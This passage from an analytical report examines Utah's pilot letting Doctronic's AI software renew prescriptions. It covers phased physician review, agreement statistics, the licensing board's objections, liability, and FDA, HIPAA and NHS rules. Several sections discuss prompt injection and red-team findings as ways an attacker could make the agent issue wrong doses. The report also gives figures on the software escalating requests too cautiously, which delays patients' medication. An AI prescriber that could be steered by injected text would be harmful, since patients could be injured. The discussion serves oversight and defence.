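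The permitted list has about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and uses this to argue that Doctronic can do without some patients' full records. But physicians routinely check kidney function and potassium in patients on lisinopril, and thyroid hormone in patients on levothyroxine, and both drugs are on the list. In the same memorandum, the office asks for blood test results from patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed one drug, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*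 (2026).

Under the agreement, a patient who needs more lisinopril goes through these steps:

1. She proves her identity through an outside service.
2. She uploads a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and the software reads the drug and dose from it.
3. The software looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the request to a physician.
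4. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days at the same dose, or escalates the request to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI system.

A patient who altered the photograph to show 40 mg instead of 10 mg would probably fail at step 3. The only comparable check on her answers at step 4 is the pharmacy records of her other drugs.

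### Physician review and reporting

Human review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level of write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 3 (prepared action) |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 4 (execution within preset limits) |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | 4 |

Under the agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients across the whole list of drugs, or about 1.3 patients per drug. News reports have described the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much bigger test.

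Utah has told its Medical Licensing Board that phase 2 will start only after Doctronic demonstrates "consistent safety". The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no thresholds for them. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose software renews psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the state counted agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's 91% would be well below both thresholds.

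The software must escalate a request if the case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one. But from phase 2, a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any physician has seen it. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber. The pharmacist can tell from the AI label, though, that the named physician may not have made the decision.

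Each month, Doctronic has to report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what patients complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. It doesn't have to contact patients afterwards to look for harm, so a patient who faints and goes to an emergency department might never appear in a report.

### Results from the first five months

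Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main figures, which the state published in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), the physician wanted more information. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that makes:

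| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 87 |

The physician and the software agreed on about 85% of all requests. When they disagreed, the software was more often too cautious than too lenient, which is the better error for most drugs. But caution can also harm patients, for example if they run out of blood-pressure tablets while they wait.

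When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where it was recommended. That leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither supported. However, the second review could only raise the percentage, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, so fewer than 250 patients had probably gone through it by May. Even if all 250 had made one request each, the 91% would be based on 180 recommended renewals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

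Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. It also reports that reviewers agree with the software about as often as with each other. The comparison is fair because no one can expect software to agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. But two physicians working from the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong.

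Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help the 87 patients per 1,000 whose cases the system escalated needlessly. But tuning would also change the software being tested, and some of the new approvals could be wrong, so the state would need new results before relying on the tuned version.

### Agreement and patient outcomes

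Suppose the patient on lisinopril has started to feel faint when she stands up, but she blames the hot weather and doesn't mention it. The software recommends renewal, and a physician who reads the same answers agrees. This counts as a success in the pilot even if she falls and breaks her hip a week later. If the physician asks for a potassium result instead, that counts as a disagreement, even if the result is normal and the patient does well.

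Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. Their agreement is therefore some evidence of how well the software weighs a patient's answers, but much weaker evidence of whether it asked the right questions. The reviewers may also have missed some errors, as physicians often do when a machine's suggestion looks plausible.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic classed disagreements between physicians and the software as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. This is mildly reassuring, but a lack of reports is weak evidence when nobody has to look for harm. The office also acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of those measurements come in later phases.

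A better study would contact patients after 30 and 90 days and check whether they had gone to hospital. It would also follow similar patients who renewed their prescriptions through a clinic, because some people on blood-pressure tablets faint no matter who handles the renewal.

### What 250 correct renewals would show

If an agent processed 250 representative renewals without an error, the rule used for the bank's invoice agent would put its true error rate below about 1.2% (3/250), with 95% confidence. Up to about 120 in every 10,000 renewals could still be wrong.

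With three errors among the 250, the upper bound would rise to about 3%. With no errors among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it would fall to 0.24%. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 renewals causes a serious injury, the pilot would need about 30,000 renewals without one.

The bound also applies only to the mix of drugs that patients requested. If two patients renewed lisinopril and both renewals were correct, the error rate for lisinopril could still be as high as 78%, so it matters whether Utah reviews 250 patients in total or 250 per class of drug.

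In phase 3, a small sample may miss rare mistakes. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance. A hospital could improve these odds by reviewing a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs, such as blood thinners, and a smaller share of those for vitamins.

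As with the bank's invoices, none of these figures covers attacks. An attacker looks for a request that the software handles badly, as Mindgard's researchers did with Doctronic's public chatbot. An agent could process 10,000 honest requests correctly and still fail every time against one particular injection.

The state's assessment has this gap. According to its status page, an outside red-team test, in which security specialists attack the system, found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the likely harm to "typical users" and that hard limits block controlled substances. But attackers aren't typical users, and most of the drugs on the list could hurt somebody. The agreement requires general security measures, such as keeping test systems apart from live ones, but doesn't mention prompt injection. Utah could fix this by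 requiring a new red-team test before each phase.

### The Medical Licensing Board's request for suspension

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician must consider side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this assessment, patients who keep renewing could stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians wrote to the Board urging strong safeguards and physician oversight.

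The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the Board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, and reminded its members that their role is advisory.

This was a reasonable answer for phase 1, when the pilot was closer to a physician's drafting tool than an independent prescriber. It didn't settle the Board's main objection, which was to renewals without a physician's authorisation. The state was also relying on physician review to make the pilot safe while using the pilot to test whether each renewal needed that review first.

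The dispute led to changes. The state and the Board set up a joint working group, and the state's slides list outside validation of the data, stricter requirements on patient records and clearer terms on liability. Nolla Health later met the Board before Utah approved its acne-prescribing app. A physician chosen by the Board will oversee the prescription reviews.

### The case for access to care

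Utah's best argument is that many patients have no careful physician to turn to instead of the software. The state's May memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. For this reason, the office rejected a rule that would have limited AI renewals to patients whose health record Doctronic could retrieve or who agreed, by their second visit to the platform, to one free telehealth appointment. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal.

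Existing renewals can be hasty too. According to the memorandum, covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Software that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than either. But an emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days. The office concedes that a patient's longer history matters most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's target.

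The shortage of providers may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that up to 40% of today's providers could retire by 2035. He sees AI as a way to help fill the gap while training catches up.

Doctronic's claims about lives saved warrant more caution. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication, and says about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting prescriptions. But he counts being unable to afford the drug as friction, and a quick renewal doesn't solve that. It also doesn't help patients who forget their tablets or stop because of side effects. To support its claims, Doctronic would have to show that patients in the pilot miss fewer doses.

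### Liability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she said that courts haven't settled who is liable when such software harms someone, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide. She considers most of the drugs on the list low-risk, but warned of scope creep, in which approval of one AI product soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended.

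When the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, they disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard. The agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient financial resources but doesn't specifically require insurance, so the state should check what the policy excludes. A policy that excluded cyberattacks, for example, might not pay for an injury caused by prompt injection.

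The evidence for scope creep is already fairly strong. Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes what each may do:

| Company | What the software may do | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renew non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults | Before each renewal at first, afterwards in later phases |
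| Nolla Health | Choose and prescribe eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients beforehand, next 400 weekly, then at least 10% monthly |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft pelvic-floor exercise plans | Physical therapists review the plans at first |

Nolla's app makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's software, because it starts a treatment instead of continuing one. But the drugs it prescribes are much safer, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A regulator that wanted to test AI prescribing carefully might well begin with drugs like these. The pace is a greater concern, because the state asks the Board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, although the published results of the first pilot don't yet cover patient outcomes. Pavelle also hopes to add drugs to Doctronic's list, possibly including injectable ones, but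 only after the system has proved safe and effective.

The newer pilots have some better safeguards. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. For the longer term, Utah is considering several approaches, including clinical trials and licensing AI after a supervised "digital residency". Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues that AI prescribers should meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians.

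### FDA rules on devices and decision support

Utah can suspend its own laws but not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's chart or clinical guidelines.
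- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent might qualify for the exemption if it drafts a lisinopril renewal and shows the physician the results behind it, but not if it sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy, because then no professional receives a recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient towards tools that offer a single recommendation, but it can't use guidance to remove conditions that Congress set.

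So far the FDA has taken no action against Doctronic. In January it described the pilot as outside its purview. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an FDA spokesperson later said the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots, and that it has signalled no plan to intervene. The FDA could still change its position, and Utah's agreement wouldn't protect Doctronic if it did.

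If an agent were regulated as a medical device, its maker would have security duties as well as clinical ones. Makers of internet-connected devices that need FDA review must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. Prompt injection would reasonably belong in that plan, but the requirement doesn't apply to software that the FDA treats as exempt.

### HIPAA and certified health records

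The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information, requires hospitals and the suppliers that handle patient data for them to assess risks to electronic records, control who can use the records, log activity, and protect the data from improper alteration or destruction. The rule doesn't name prompt injection, but a hospital that gives an agent write access and ignores prompt injection would struggle to defend its risk assessment.

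HIPAA is less useful against an agent's clinical mistakes. An agent with permission to prepare orders can enter 40 mg instead of 10 mg without any break-in or invalid login. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed stricter security requirements, including an inventory of technology, multi-factor authentication and yearly penetration tests. An inventory would help a hospital find agents that staff had connected without approval, but it wouldn't detect dosing errors.

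A separate federal programme certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals have financial reasons to use certified products. The programme's rules require certified systems to let outside apps read standard patient data, but don't require them to accept changes from those apps. The developer and the hospital therefore largely decide what the apps can change.

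Since January 2025, certified record systems that supply predictive decision-support tools have also had to show users how the developer trained and tested those tools. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping this requirement and removing more than half of the certification criteria. It argues that the rules burden developers and that few clinicians read the disclosures. Busy physicians may well not read them, but a hospital's safety team can still use them. If the department drops the requirement, hospitals will need to ask for the same information in their contracts.

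### England's clinical safety cases

In England, two NHS standards cover health software that could affect patients. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each organisation must appoint a suitably trained registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. The safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the software is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

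The hazard log lists ways in which the software could harm a patient. For each one, the team estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, adds controls, and then estimates the remaining risk. Part of a log for an agent that renews lisinopril might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible causes | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Misread note, forged letter, prompt injection | Code copies the dose from the last signed order | Tests with altered letters planted in dummy charts |
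| Drug continues when it should stop | New kidney disease, unreported fainting | Recent blood test, regular physician visits | Follow-up of patients after 30 and 90 days |
| Two live orders | Agent creates an order but can't close the old one | Software checks for duplicates | Monthly count of duplicate orders |
| Patient runs out of tablets | Agent is too cautious, physician is slow to reply | Time limit on escalated requests | Record of delays and missed doses |

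Neither standard mentions prompt injection, but this method can cover it because the log starts with the harm and works back to the causes. A clinical safety officer has to ask what happens to the patient if the dose is wrong, whether the cause is an attacker or a typing mistake, while a security team might ask only whether an attacker can get in. The method also covers write access directly, since any change that could harm a patient belongs in the log.

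Likelihood is the weak part of a risk assessment because a team can test an agent on old requests to estimate how often it misreads a dose, but has no such record for attacks. The team might score the likelihood of an attack as "very low" only because nobody has noticed one. It would be safer to assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed and show that the other controls still keep the wrong dose from reaching the patient.

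| Rules | Force | Prompt injection | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement | Binds Doctronic while it runs | Not named; general security duties | Only renewals of listed drugs |
| FDA device law | Binding, but exempts some software | Not named; security plans for connected devices | Only if the software counts as a device |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding; stricter version proposed in January 2025 | Not named; belongs in the risk assessment | Covers improper changes, not poor clinical decisions |
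| US record certification | Voluntary; cuts proposed in December 2025 | Not named | Requires read access for apps, not write access |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory for NHS care in England | Not named; belongs in the hazard log | Covers any change that could harm a patient |

Under DCB0160, a hospital can't simply adopt the manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer might assume that a physician reads each order on a screen that shows both the old and new doses, while the hospital's screen shows only the new dose and a single physician signs 200 orders a day. The hospital has to check such assumptions on its own wards, and check them again when the manufacturer replaces the model.
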